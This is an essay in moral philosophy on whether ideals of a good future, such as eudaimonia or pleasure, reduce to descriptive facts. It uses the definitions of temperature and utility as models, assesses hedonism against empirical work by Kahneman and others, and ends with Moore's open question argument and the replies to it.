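# Whether Ideals of a Good Future Reduce to Descriptive Facts

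## What it means for an ideal to reduce to facts, and how temperature and utility do it

An ideal is a standard by which people judge a life, or a whole future, as better or worse. Aristotle's ideal was eudaimonia, his word for the highest human good. Bloomfield (2023), in *Function, Fitness, Flourishing*, gives the usual translation, flourishing or happiness. Other writers have proposed pleasure, the satisfaction of informed desires, or fun. Anyone who describes a good future relies on some such ideal, often without naming it. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could state an ideal like this in purely descriptive terms, or whether every statement of it must include some judgement about what is good.

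If an ideal reduces to descriptive facts, then whether one future is better than another is a question of fact, perhaps a very hard one, and research can in principle make progress on it. If it does not, two people could agree on every observable fact about two futures and still disagree about which is better, and no further observation could settle the disagreement.

The modern debate dates from 1903, when the philosopher G. E. Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* that goodness is not a natural property. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), his rejection of moral naturalism, the view that goodness is a natural property, shaped moral theory for nearly a century. Philosophers began to build new versions of moral naturalism in the 1980s, and it is now among the most popular positions in the field.

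Temperature and utility, two concepts from outside ethics, show what a successful reduction would look like. "Hot" once described only how things feel, but physicists now define temperature exactly. "Utility" was once a loose word for satisfaction or usefulness, but decision theorists now define it precisely and can say how to determine it.

### Descriptive facts and evaluative claims

A descriptive fact is one we can state without words such as "good", "bad", "ought" or "reason". An example is that most adults in a town sleep eight hours a night. An evaluative claim is a claim that something is good, bad, better or worth pursuing, such as that the town's people live well.

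A report of what people think or want can contain the word "good" and still be descriptive. Someone who reports that Maria thinks friendship is good has not evaluated anything, and could have reported instead what Maria would choose. Words like "brave" and "cruel" are harder to classify as descriptive or evaluative because they seem to do both at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Frank Jackson proposes counting every doubtful word as evaluative. That is a sensible precaution with ideals, because "healthy", "mature" and "thriving" all look like plain description, but a definition of eudaimonia that relied on them might assume what it was meant to explain.

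A good life for one person is also different from a good future for everyone. Even if researchers agreed on how well any single life goes for the person who lives it, they could still disagree about whether ten billion people with fairly good lives make a better future than one billion with superb ones. They could also disagree about whether inequality between those lives matters in itself, or whether a forest adds anything to a future in which nobody sees it. Eudaimonia is primarily an ideal for a life. Somebody who wants to reduce the goodness of a future to facts has to reduce both the goodness of each life and the rule that combines them.

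### Three senses of reduction

To reduce an ideal is to show that descriptive terms can pick out what an evaluative term refers to. Taken too literally, this definition is easy to satisfy. The phrase "the subject of *Principia Ethica*" refers to goodness and contains no evaluative word, yet nobody learns from it which lives are good. Philosophers want a closer relation between the evaluative and descriptive terms, and they have used the word "reduction" for at least three such relations.

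One kind of reduction is sameness of meaning. "Bachelor" and "unmarried man" mean the same thing, so anyone who understands both can see that they apply to the same people. The claim that "good" means "pleasant" is a reduction of this kind, and we should be able to test it just by thinking about what the two words mean.

Another is synthetic identity, which people discover by inquiry and could not have found by analysing meanings. The standard example is water and H2O. A fluent English speaker in 1700 knew what "water" meant but not that water was H2O, because finding that out took chemistry. If goodness and pleasure were one property in this way, the two words could still differ in meaning.

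Philosophers also say that a thing reduces to the more fundamental things that make it up, as a table does to its atoms. This relation is composition. It differs from identity, which holds in both directions: if water is H2O, then H2O is water. If one thing is less fundamental than another, the reverse can't also be true, so nothing can be both identical to a thing and less fundamental than it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a view on which being right is the same property as conducing to pleasure. On that view, rightness is identical to the whole complex property and less fundamental than pleasure, which is one ingredient of it. Since philosophers use "reduces to" for both relations, the claim that goodness reduces to pleasure could mean either one.

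Composition can also hold without a useful description. Nicholas Sturgeon defends the view that moral facts are natural facts and nothing over and above them, but he denies that this means anyone can define moral words in non-moral terms.

Supervenience, the claim that two possible worlds alike in every natural fact cannot differ in value, is weaker than all of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the general slogan that there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference. It explains that if a painting and its forgery match down to the last particle, they must also match in the arrangement of colours and shapes on the canvas. The encyclopedia's *Supervenience in Ethics* uses the example of a bank manager who wrongly embezzles a client's money. It seems impossible that a second act could match the first in the sum, the method, the client's trust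 and every consequence, and yet be right.

Most people find it plausible that value supervenes on facts, and accepting this commits them to fairly little. Supervenience is a pattern of covariation, and accepting the pattern doesn't explain it. It also has no built-in direction, since every set of properties supervenes on itself. Value would supervene on facts even if the link between them were an endless table with one entry for each possible world and no rule behind the entries. Supervenience follows from each of the three reductions but doesn't imply any of them. Bennett (2025), in *Supervenience*, an entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports that philosophers widely agree the notion does not fully capture the sort of determination they care about. Some philosophers combine supervenience with further premises to argue that value is natural, and those arguments belong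 with the case for and against irreducible value.

### How physicists grounded temperature

People could tell a hot body from a cold one long before they had a theory of heat, though they could not say how much hotter it was or in what sense. They also knew that when a hot body touches a cold one, the hot one cools and the cold one warms until the change stops. Temperature is what the two bodies then have in common. This description gives temperature a role without using any evaluative words, and it leaves open what plays that role.

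The entropy S of a body measures how many microscopic arrangements of its parts are compatible with its overall state. It equals k ln W, where W is the number of arrangements and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system does not fall.

Now let two bodies touch, cut off from everything else, and let a small amount of energy dE pass from body 1 to body 2. Body 1 loses entropy at the rate dS₁/dE₁, and body 2 gains it at the rate dS₂/dE₂. The transfer raises the total as long as body 2's rate is the larger, and the flow stops when the two rates are equal. So the rate dS/dE (with volume and number of particles held fixed) is what the bodies share once the change has stopped. The body with the smaller rate gives up energy, which makes it the hotter one, and physicists therefore define temperature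 as the inverse of the rate:

1/T = dS/dE

By this definition, if one joule flows from a large body at 400 K to a large body at 300 K, the hot body loses 1/400 = 0.0025 joules per kelvin of entropy and the cold body gains 1/300 ≈ 0.0033, so the total rises by about 0.0008. A joule flowing the other way would lower the total by the same amount, which is why heat does not flow unaided from cold to hot.

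The popular statement that temperature is mean kinetic energy comes from one special case, the monatomic ideal gas. This is a gas of single atoms that move freely and exert no forces on each other at a distance. For N such atoms with total energy E, the number of arrangements grows in proportion to E raised to the power 3N/2 (very nearly, when N is large). The entropy is then (3/2)Nk ln E plus terms that do not depend on E, and its rate of change with energy is 3Nk/2E. Setting that equal to 1/T gives E = (3/2)NkT. All the energy in this gas is kinetic, so for each atom:

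mean kinetic energy = (3/2)kT

At 300 K, roughly the temperature of a warm room, the mean kinetic energy per atom is 1.5 × 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 ≈ 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules. This figure is the same for every monatomic ideal gas. Helium atoms at that temperature typically move at about 1,370 metres per second. Argon atoms are ten times heavier but typically move at about 430 metres per second, so their mean kinetic energy is the same.

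The formula fails, though, as a general account of temperature. The conduction electrons in a piece of copper at 300 K have a mean kinetic energy around a hundred times larger than (3/2)kT, for quantum-mechanical reasons, and they would keep nearly all of it at absolute zero. The radiation inside a hot oven has a temperature but contains no atoms. Physicists can also prepare the nuclear spins of a crystal in a state where adding energy lowers the entropy. The general definition, 1/T = dS/dE, then gives a negative temperature, which mean kinetic energy can't be. That definition applies in all of these cases. Temperature amounts to mean kinetic energy in one kind of material, and the general definition explains why.

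Bloomfield raises a separate doubt about the reduction of heat to mean kinetic energy, which philosophers often cite as a model of success. He calls it problematic because the second law has a direction in time and the laws of statistical mechanics do not. This doesn't undermine the definition of T, which takes the second law as given. But it does show that the textbook example of a finished reduction has unresolved problems, and a reduction of value should not have to meet a higher standard than the best reductions in physics.

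Temperature is an example of synthetic identity, one of the three senses of reduction. Temperature is the inverse of the rate at which entropy grows with energy, but nobody who read a thermometer in 1750 meant that, and nobody could have discovered it by reflecting on the word "hot".

### How decision theorists grounded utility

Preference, like warmth, starts as a ranking. A person can say that she prefers tea to coffee, and coffee to milk, without being able to say by how much. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get quantities from rankings by asking about gambles as well as sure things. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had made a similar suggestion in 1926.

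A "lottery" is any option that gives each of its possible outcomes with a known probability. Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, sets out five conditions, or axioms, on how a person ranks lotteries, with the caution that they are not exactly the ones von Neumann and Morgenstern used. For any lotteries L, M and N:

- Completeness: she ranks L at least as high as M, or M at least as high as L (or both, in which case she is indifferent).
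- Transitivity: if she ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, she ranks L at least as high as N.
- Continuity: if she prefers L to M and M to N, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, that makes her indifferent between M and a gamble with chance p of L and chance 1 − p of N.
- Independence: if somebody mixes L and M with the same third lottery N, in the same proportions, the two mixtures stand in the same order as L and M did.
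- Reduction of compound lotteries: she is indifferent between two lotteries that give the same outcomes the same overall chances, however many stages each has.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem is that a person's preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that she always ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

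EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then u(B) must equal the expected utility of the gamble, which is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. This places B 70% of the way from C to A on her utility scale.

The same case illustrates the proof. Suppose she is offered a new lottery with an even chance of B or C. By Independence, she can swap B for the gamble she likes exactly as much. By Reduction, she can then collapse the resulting two-stage lottery into a single one with a 0.5 × 0.7 = 35% chance of A, and C otherwise. Independence also implies that, between two gambles on A and C, she prefers the one with the better chance of A, so she must prefer the new lottery to, say, a 30% chance of A. The general proof converts each prize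 in every lottery into its equivalent gamble between the best and worst outcomes, collapses the stages, and compares the resulting chances of the best outcome, which are the lotteries' expected utilities.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 10 and add 20, A scores 30, B scores 27 and C scores 20. The gamble then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 20 = 27, which again equals B's. Any function of the form v = au + b, with a positive, represents her preferences equally well, and no other function does. Decision theorists therefore say that utility is unique up to a positive linear transformation. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. Squaring the original utilities would keep A above B and B above C, but it would break the tie between B and the gamble, because B would score 0.49 and the gamble would still score 0.7.

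This freedom limits what the numbers can mean. Rescaling preserves ratios of differences, so it is a fact about her that the step from B to A is three sevenths of the step from C to B. The claim that B is worth 70% as much as A doesn't state a fact about her, because the figure is 90% on the other scale. We also can't use the numbers to compare one person's utility with another's, which is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to define a good future by adding up preferences.

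The axioms have critics. Completeness is doubtful when the options differ greatly in kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of choosing between a world where two more people learn to read and a world where two more people reach the age of sixty. Whole futures differ from one another much more than these two worlds do. The well-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. Someone who ranks B at least as high as A, C at least as high as B, and yet A strictly above C will trade A for B, trade B for C, and then pay to get A back. She then has A again but less money, and she could repeat the same trades and lose more.

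Many people make choices that violate independence. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case in the early 1950s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives a version of it. A person first chooses between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. She then chooses between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. Many people take the certain money in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. No utility function fits both answers, because the first requires 0.34u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33u($2,500) + 0.01u($0) and the second requires it to be smaller. Many people also feel that answering this way isn't irrational. So utility in the exact sense exists for anyone who meets the conditions, but how many people meet them is a further question.

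The theorem's axioms do not separate good preferences from bad ones, and for a theory of ideals this matters more than any of the above. Suppose the person in the example instead prefers C to B and B to A, with the same point of indifference. These inverted preferences satisfy every axiom if the original ones did, with 1 − u as their utility function. If A is a long and happy life and C is a short and wretched one, the theorem applies equally to a person who wants A for her children and to a person who wants C for them. Decision theorists do not claim otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the subject as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate, and adds that the standard theory cannot even describe a person's reasons for her preferences. Stefánsson likewise treats the utility numbers as a way of describing preferences, not as a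 record of anything the person must recognise in herself.

Utility therefore reduces in a different sense from temperature. In decision theory, "utility" means whatever numbers represent a person's preferences in this way, so the word is linked to the facts by definition. The discovery was the proof that, under stated conditions, such numbers exist and are nearly unique. The preferences they represent are descriptive facts about a person, whether preferences are dispositions to choose, as many economists have held, or judgements about what is more desirable, as most philosophers hold.

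### Five tests

The successful reductions of temperature and utility share a pattern that gives four tests for any ideal that someone claims to have grounded in facts. A fifth test comes from what ideals are for.

| Test | Temperature | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Role: can anyone say in descriptive terms what the thing does? | It becomes equal when bodies in contact stop exchanging heat | It ranks lotteries as the person ranks them |
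| Filler: does something play that role? | The inverse of dS/dE | The chance of the best outcome that makes the person indifferent |
| Uniqueness: is the filler fixed, up to a stated rescaling? | Yes, up to the size of the degree | Yes, up to a positive linear transformation |
| Measurement: do independent methods agree? | Yes, very closely | Yes, where the person's preferences satisfy the axioms |
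| Authority: does it give people reasons to pursue it, whether or not they already want to? | Never had to | Never had to |

Temperature does better on the measurement test than utility does. Physicists can find the temperature of a furnace from the pressure of a gas, the electrical noise in a resistor or the colour of the glow. These methods rest on different laws and give the same answer. (How people came to trust thermometers before those laws were known bears on whether anyone could measure flourishing.) Utility allows cross-checks too. If the person in the example is indifferent between some outcome D and an even chance of A or C, then u(D) = 0.5. She ought then to be indifferent between B and a gamble with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of D, because the gamble's expected utility is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, the same as B's. Real people can fail such checks, as the Allais choices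 show. When they do, the fault may lie with the questions or with the person, or the person may have no single utility function.

Authority is the power of an ideal to give people reasons to pursue it, whether or not they already want to. Nobody expects temperature to have this power. A reading of 300 K gives a person a reason to open the window only if she wants to be cooler. Utility starts from what a person wants, so it cannot give her a reason to want something else. Decision theorists do hold that people ought to satisfy the axioms, and the money pump is an argument for one of the axioms, so the theory has some authority. But that authority covers only how a person's preferences fit together, and someone who wants a wretched life for her children can still satisfy every axiom.

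The role test is much harder for ideals such as eudaimonia and flourishing than it was for temperature, because people offer these ideals as things worth pursuing. Someone who shows no interest in flourishing is supposed to be missing something. Suppose a philosopher says that the good life is whatever people in fact seek when they are well informed. That role is descriptive, or close to it, but a person who seeks something else can ask why it should concern her. If the philosopher instead says that the good life is whatever people have reason to seek, she has an answer, but the definition now uses the word "reason", which a descriptive statement may not contain.

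## The view that pleasure is the measure of a good future

The simplest proposal for reducing an ideal to facts is that goodness is pleasure. On this view, called hedonism, the best future is the one with the greatest total of pleasure minus pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who write about reduction almost always use hedonism when they need an example. It is a natural choice because nearly everyone agrees that pleasure is at least one good thing, and whether a person is enjoying herself looks like an ordinary matter of fact.

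Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, published the classic version of this view in 1789. He called pleasure and pain our "sovereign masters" and held that they determine both what people do and what they ought to do. To judge an action, he would weigh each pleasure and pain it causes by its intensity, its duration, how likely it is and how soon it would come, then add up the results for each person and add those totals together. This method covers both how good each life is and how to combine lives. But the rule for combining lives doesn't follow from the claim that goodness is pleasure, since someone could accept that claim and still deny that mild pleasures for a million people make up for one person's agony.

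### The argument from how pleasure feels

Bentham thought that nobody could give a direct proof of his basic principle, but some modern hedonists have tried to argue for it. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu begins with moral disagreement in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*. Societies have differed over slavery, vengeance, the treatment of animals and even genocide. In the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for insolence and for sleeping with his mother's suitors, and the poem treats this as a minor part of a happy ending. If moral questions have objective answers, at least one side in each dispute is wrong, so a great many moral beliefs are false and the usual ways of forming them must be unreliable. Sinhababu concludes that we should give up every moral belief that no reliable process supports.

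Sinhababu knows of one reliable process, phenomenal introspection, which means attending to what an experience is like. He argues that just as a person who attends to her experience of a lemon can tell that the experience is bright, a person who attends to pleasure can tell that it is good. *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism* (2022) adds that if pleasure is the only good thing that any reliable process has found, the simplest hypothesis is that pleasure and goodness are the same thing. This would be a synthetic identity, like that of water and H2O, which chemists infer without testing all water.

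The argument has no force for anyone who denies that moral questions have objective answers, since disagreement then doesn't imply error. It also relies heavily on the word "good". Everyone finds that pleasure feels good, but the argument was meant to establish that this makes it good in the sense in which one future is better than another, and G. E. Moore held that this question always stays open. Sinhababu accepts that when two things are identical in the way water and H2O are, a person can know that one is present without being in a position to know that the other is. So introspection could reveal pleasure perfectly and still not reveal that pleasure is goodness. He tries to fill this gap by proposing that moral feelings such as hope and delight represent things accurately by resembling them, as sadness felt for a friend is accurate if she is sad. On his view, the only thing a pleasant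 feeling resembles is pleasure. The proposal is ingenious, but most feelings don't seem to work that way. For example, fear of a cliff can be appropriate even though the fear doesn't resemble the cliff.

Hedonists who think that the value of pleasure is a property separate from the pleasure itself are in a worse position. In a 2022 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that direct acquaintance with a feeling doesn't explain how anyone could know about this property.

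Sharon Hewitt (later Sharon Rawlette), in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism* (2008), tries to close the gap between descriptive facts and value by tracing the concept of goodness to experience. She argues that all pleasant experiences share a felt quality and that people acquired their idea of intrinsic goodness from it, which would make it a conceptual truth that an experience with this quality is good. Some of her evidence comes from patients who take morphine or have damage to the brain's anterior cingulate cortex. They sometimes report that they still feel pain but no longer mind it. Hewitt infers that ordinary pain has two parts, a bodily sensation and a felt badness, and that these patients have only the sensation.

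Christine Korsgaard, whom Hewitt quotes, instead thinks that the painfulness of pain is just our inclination to fight the sensation, which is why lying down helps. The clinical cases fit both accounts, because the morphine could be removing either a felt badness or an impulse to resist the sensation. Hewitt also says that the felt quality "can only be accurately described in normative terms". So even if she is right about it, she has found goodness in experience without stating it descriptively, and her view is not a reduction like that of temperature.

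### Adding up moments

Judging a future by its pleasure requires a way to measure pleasure. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes "experienced utility", which is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is, from the utility that decision theorists infer from choices. It describes a man with profound amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he is indifferent between the toasters. The utility inferred from his choices is therefore the same for both, even though the shock makes the experienced utility of one lower.

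Their basic quantity is instant utility, which is how good or bad a moment feels at the time. People can report it with a number or a dial. The total utility of an episode is then an area under a curve:

U = ∫ v(u(t)) dt

Here u(t) is the rating at time t, and v is a function that turns ratings into amounts of pleasure, with v(0) = 0. The paper proves that totals can take this form if and only if three conditions hold. Adding a neutral stretch to an episode leaves its total unchanged. Raising the rating of any moment never lowers the total. Replacing one part of an episode with a part with a higher total always raises the total of the whole. The order of the moments therefore makes no difference to the total. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective Happiness*, defines a person's happiness over a period as the average instant utility over that time.

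Suppose a woman rates each hour of two afternoons from −10 to 10, with 0 as neutral. On the first she takes a three-hour walk and rates every hour at 2, for a total of 6. On the second she queues for two hours at −1 and then hears an hour of music at 7, for a total of 7 − 2 = 5. The walk has the higher total, but this comparison assumes that her ratings are proportional to how good or bad each hour felt. If the music in fact felt five times as good as an hour of walking, it should count as 10, and the second afternoon would total 8 to the walk's 6. The hours are ranked in the same order either way. The theorem guarantees that a suitable v exists but doesn't identify it.

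The zero point also matters whenever the totals cover different amounts of life, because a modest error in it can reverse the ranking of two futures. Suppose one future has ten billion people whose ratings average 2, another has one billion whose ratings average 9, and all the lives are equally long. Per unit of time, the totals are 20 billion and 9 billion, so the future with more people ranks higher. But if people who answer 0 are in fact slightly miserable, and the true neutral point is 1.5, the totals become 5 billion and 7.5 billion, and the future with fewer people ranks higher.

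The sum requires a true zero, meaningful distances between ratings, and a scale that stays the same across times and people. Kahneman and colleagues have some evidence for each. They compare pleasure to felt warmth. A person who keeps one hand in each of two pails of warm water, at different temperatures, will eventually say that both hands feel neither hot nor cold, which suggests that the neutral experience is constant even when its cause is not. In a study of colonoscopy, an observer estimated the discomfort of 53 patients every minute, and the average of the worst and last estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later evaluations. This is good evidence that people can roughly judge one another's pain in a clinic, but much weaker evidence that grief and sunbathing belong on one scale. Kahneman and colleagues themselves expect the scale to shift between situations as different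 as a person's infancy and adulthood.

Dividing a life into parts is also difficult, because an afternoon with a book may be dull or delightful depending on the morning before it. Kahneman and colleagues handle this by requiring the afternoon's ratings to include any effect of the morning. *Back to Kahneman* (2024) argues that it may be hard to find episodes that are independent of one another and whose ratings capture everything relevant.

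Kahneman and colleagues say their method applies where "a separate value judgment" has already identified experienced utility as a relevant standard, so they did not mean it as a reduction of goodness.

### The cold-water experiment

Most reports of how people's lives have gone rely on memory, and economists usually infer utility from choices. Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, tested whether memory and choice follow the sum of pleasure and pain felt moment by moment. In one trial, thirty-two male students held one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed by about one degree and remained unpleasant. Half did the short trial first. During both trials, the students turned a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. The experimenter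 later told them they would have to repeat one trial and let them choose which.

Although the long trial contained all the discomfort of the short one and more, 22 of the 32 students (69%) chose to repeat it. Of the 21 whose discomfort had dropped by at least two points during the extra half minute, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. On average, the students also said afterwards that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall.

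The researchers' explanation is that people judge a past episode mainly by its worst moment and its last one. The 21 students averaged 8.5 on the dial at 60 seconds and 4.4 at 90. If their discomfort fell steadily, the extra half minute added about 194 units (30 × 6.45) to their total discomfort. But if we take 8.5 as the worst moment of both trials, the average of worst and last is 8.5 for the short trial and (8.5 + 4.4)/2 = 6.45 for the long one, so they would remember the long trial as milder.

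The same team repeated the experiment with 37 new participants and no dial, and 24 of them (65%) chose the long trial. Kahneman and the physician Donald Redelmeier then tried a version with 682 colonoscopy patients. For a random half, they left the instrument in place for about a minute after the examination, and these patients rated the procedure better overall. Later work mostly tests the general pattern. Scharbert et al. (2025) report that recent studies have extended it to people's retrospective judgements of their well-being. *The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* describes similar results for vocabulary exercises. But the longer exercises also contained more words, so the experiments are weak evidence that people neglect duration itself.

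Memory and choice are therefore poor measures of summed pleasure, at least for short unpleasant episodes. The results also count against Bentham's claim that pleasure and pain determine what we do, because these students acted on their memory of the pain. The sum is probably the right standard for cold water, since nearly everyone picked the short trial when the researchers showed people descriptions of a long and a short one side by side. But many people think, after reflection, that a life which starts badly and ends well is better than one with the same moments in reverse. The sum treats those two lives as equal, and an experiment about cold water can't show that these people are mistaken.

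### Whether pleasure is one kind of thing

Adding up pleasures only makes sense if they are amounts of the same thing. Eating chocolate, finishing a proof and hearing that a friend has recovered do not obviously share a feeling. Fred Feldman thinks pleasures have almost nothing in common as feelings, and he treats pleasure as fundamentally an attitude. Sinhababu replies that a lemon and a sunny sky look different, yet both look bright, and that feeling good could be a similarly thin quality that pleasures share. Nelson (2020) defends a similar view of pleasure and holds that we could in principle calculate a person's welfare by adding up her pleasures and subtracting her pains. Sinhababu allows that if pleasures turned out to feel good in fundamentally different ways, each would have its own kind of goodness. Adding them up would then require knowing how much of one kind equals a given amount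 of another, and it is hard to see how we could learn this by introspection.

Pleasure can also be defined as any experience that a person wants for its own sake while she is having it. This definition is descriptive, and it explains the variety of pleasures. But it makes pleasure depend on wanting, so a hedonist needs to explain why wants should count only when they are wants for experiences.

Neuroscience gives another reason to distinguish wanting from pleasure. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues found that rats that had lost almost all the dopamine in the brain's reward pathways would starve rather than get food, but still made the normal faces when an experimenter put sugar in their mouths. Mice with unusually high dopamine worked harder for sweet food without seeming to enjoy it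 more. Berridge calls the two processes "wanting" and "liking", and suggests that in addiction "wanting" can grow without "liking". His results count against any definition of pleasure as whatever drives us to seek more. They are less of a problem for a definition in terms of considered desires, because a craving is not a considered desire. They also don't prove that pleasure is a single feeling, since a rat's face is at best indirect evidence of what the rat feels.

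A few researchers hope to find a physical quantity behind pleasure, as physicists found one behind warmth. In 2016 Michael Johnson proposed the symmetry theory of valence ("valence" means how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is). He assumes that every experience has a corresponding mathematical object with exactly the same structure, and conjectures that the more symmetrical the object is, the more pleasant the experience. If this were true, pleasure might be measurable in the same unit for any mind. There is no accepted way to work out the object for an actual brain, so the conjecture is untested. Finding that pleasant states go with orderly brain rhythms would support it only if those rhythms reliably indicated the object's symmetry. Even if the theory explained what pleasure is, it would leave open whether pleasure is what makes a future good.

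### The experience machine

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she liked. She would float in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain, believing she was writing a great novel or making a friend. If pleasure is the only good, she should plug in for life whenever the machine offers more of it than the world does. Nozick thought most of us would refuse, because we want to do certain things and be a certain sort of person, and the machine provides only the experience of this. Hedonism also implies that a future in which people live in tanks is better than one in which they have real friends, provided the people in the tanks feel slightly better and all else is equal.

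Sinhababu grants that hedonism is counterintuitive and cites the experience machine as an example. He answers that moral disagreement has already discredited the intuitions behind the objection. This is consistent, but the same reasoning also discredits the belief that genocide is wrong, except so far as its wrongness follows from the badness of displeasure.

Hedonists can also argue that people refuse to enter the machine for reasons unrelated to value, such as fear that it will break or attachment to the life they have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine and could leave it. A large majority said they would stay if their real life was that of a prisoner, and about half said they would stay if it was that of a rich artist in Monaco. If people cared most about contact with reality, far more of them should have wanted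 to leave. So some of the reluctance in Nozick's version probably comes from a preference for the familiar. But this result doesn't show that the students cared only about pleasure, since they may have stayed for the friends and projects they thought they had. In a later study, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that people were more willing to take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than to enter the machine, and more willing still to take a pill that improved how well they functioned. These findings suggest that many people value something besides how their lives feel, though they can't show that those people are right to.

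### Hedonism and the five tests

Hedonism does only moderately well on the role test. Kahneman and colleagues describe the role of pleasure in biological terms, as a signal to carry on, just as pain is a signal to stop. But hedonists have not stated in descriptive terms the role of a good future, which is to be worth bringing about. They do have a candidate for what fills that role, the feeling that Sinhababu and Nelson argue all pleasures share, although its existence is disputed.

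The summed measure could in principle be closer to unique than decision theorists' utility, since it has a natural zero and only its unit is arbitrary. That depends on the assumptions about scale and on treating pleasure and displeasure as one dimension. Kahneman notes that separate brain systems seem to produce them and that both can be active at once. Attempts to measure pleasure have partly succeeded. Observers' estimates agree fairly well with patients' reports in the clinic, but memory and choice depart systematically from moment-by-moment ratings. Researchers may be able to correct for that bias, as they could for a thermometer that always reads high.

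The two modern versions differ in whether they tie the goodness of pleasure to reasons for action. A person in severe pain hardly needs an argument that she has reason to stop it, so hedonism starts from a stronger position on this question than most views. It is much less clear why the pleasure of strangers in the far future should give her a reason to act if she doesn't care about them. Hewitt's felt goodness would supply the reason, but only because Hewitt describes the feeling in normative terms. Sinhababu treats pleasure as a descriptive fact and acknowledges that his analysis of moral concepts does not connect them with motivation or reasons. Someone could therefore agree with him that a future contains the most goodness and still ask why she should bring it about.

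## The view that value is irreducible

Non-naturalists hold that some things are good regardless of what anyone thinks of them, but that goodness is a further kind of fact, not identical to anything scientists could discover. They think that any reduction of value, whether to pleasure or to some other natural fact, will leave people asking why the future it favours is worth bringing about. Chappell, in *Why Care About Non-Natural Reasons?*, attributes the view to the thought that the parts of the world we can fully describe in descriptive terms are not enough to explain morality.

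Henry Sidgwick and several other late nineteenth-century philosophers already held views of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), Moore's version had more influence because he put much more emphasis than they had on the errors he saw in naturalism.

### The open question argument

Moore's argument is a test for definitions. If we apply it to the definition of "good" as "pleasant", it goes like this:

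1. If "good" means "pleasant", then anyone who understands both words can see that whatever is pleasant is good. The question "This is pleasant, but is it good?" is closed, like "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?"
2. But the question is open. A person can understand it perfectly and still wonder about the answer, for example when someone enjoys another person's humiliation.
3. So "good" does not mean "pleasant".
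4. The same thing happens with any other natural property we put in the place of pleasure.
5. So goodness is not identical to any natural property.

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore asks readers to notice what is in their minds when they ask whether pleasure is "after all good". He expects them to find that they are not just wondering whether pleasure is pleasant. He also applies the test to a more sophisticated definition, that to be good is to be something we desire to desire. On that definition, asking whether it is good to desire to desire friendship means asking whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it. Moore points out that nobody who asks this has anything so complicated in mind.

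One of Moore's own definitions also failed the test. In *Principia Ethica* he defined "you ought to do this" as "this will produce the most good possible". Bertrand Russell objected in 1904 that people who say we ought to do what produces the most good don't mean that what produces the most good produces the most good. Moore soon gave up the definition.

### Replies to Moore

In 1939 William Frankena objected that Moore's open question argument begs the question. A hedonist who sincerely holds that "good" means "pleasant" considers "This is pleasant, but is it good?" a closed question, so Moore can't assume it is open. Moore answered that "pleasure is good" looks nothing like "a bachelor is an unmarried man". This is fair, so the hedonist has to explain why her definition surprises other people.

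Someone who thinks value reduces to descriptive facts can say that correct definitions are often not obvious. A child can tell circles from ovals for years before she learns that a circle is the set of points at a fixed distance from a centre. If every correct analysis were obvious, no analysis could teach anybody anything. Non-naturalists such as W. D. Ross reply that a correct analysis eventually comes to seem obvious, because the child sees that this is what she meant by "circle" all along. Even people who are convinced that only pleasure is good don't come to think that "pleasant" is what they meant by "good".

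Ross's point is strong against defining "good" as "pleasant", which philosophers have had centuries to get used to, but weaker against definitions nobody has proposed yet. Moore tested a handful of definitions and generalised to all possible ones. Stephen Finlay points out that even if "good" has one correct definition, every other candidate is wrong, so we should expect a long run of failures.

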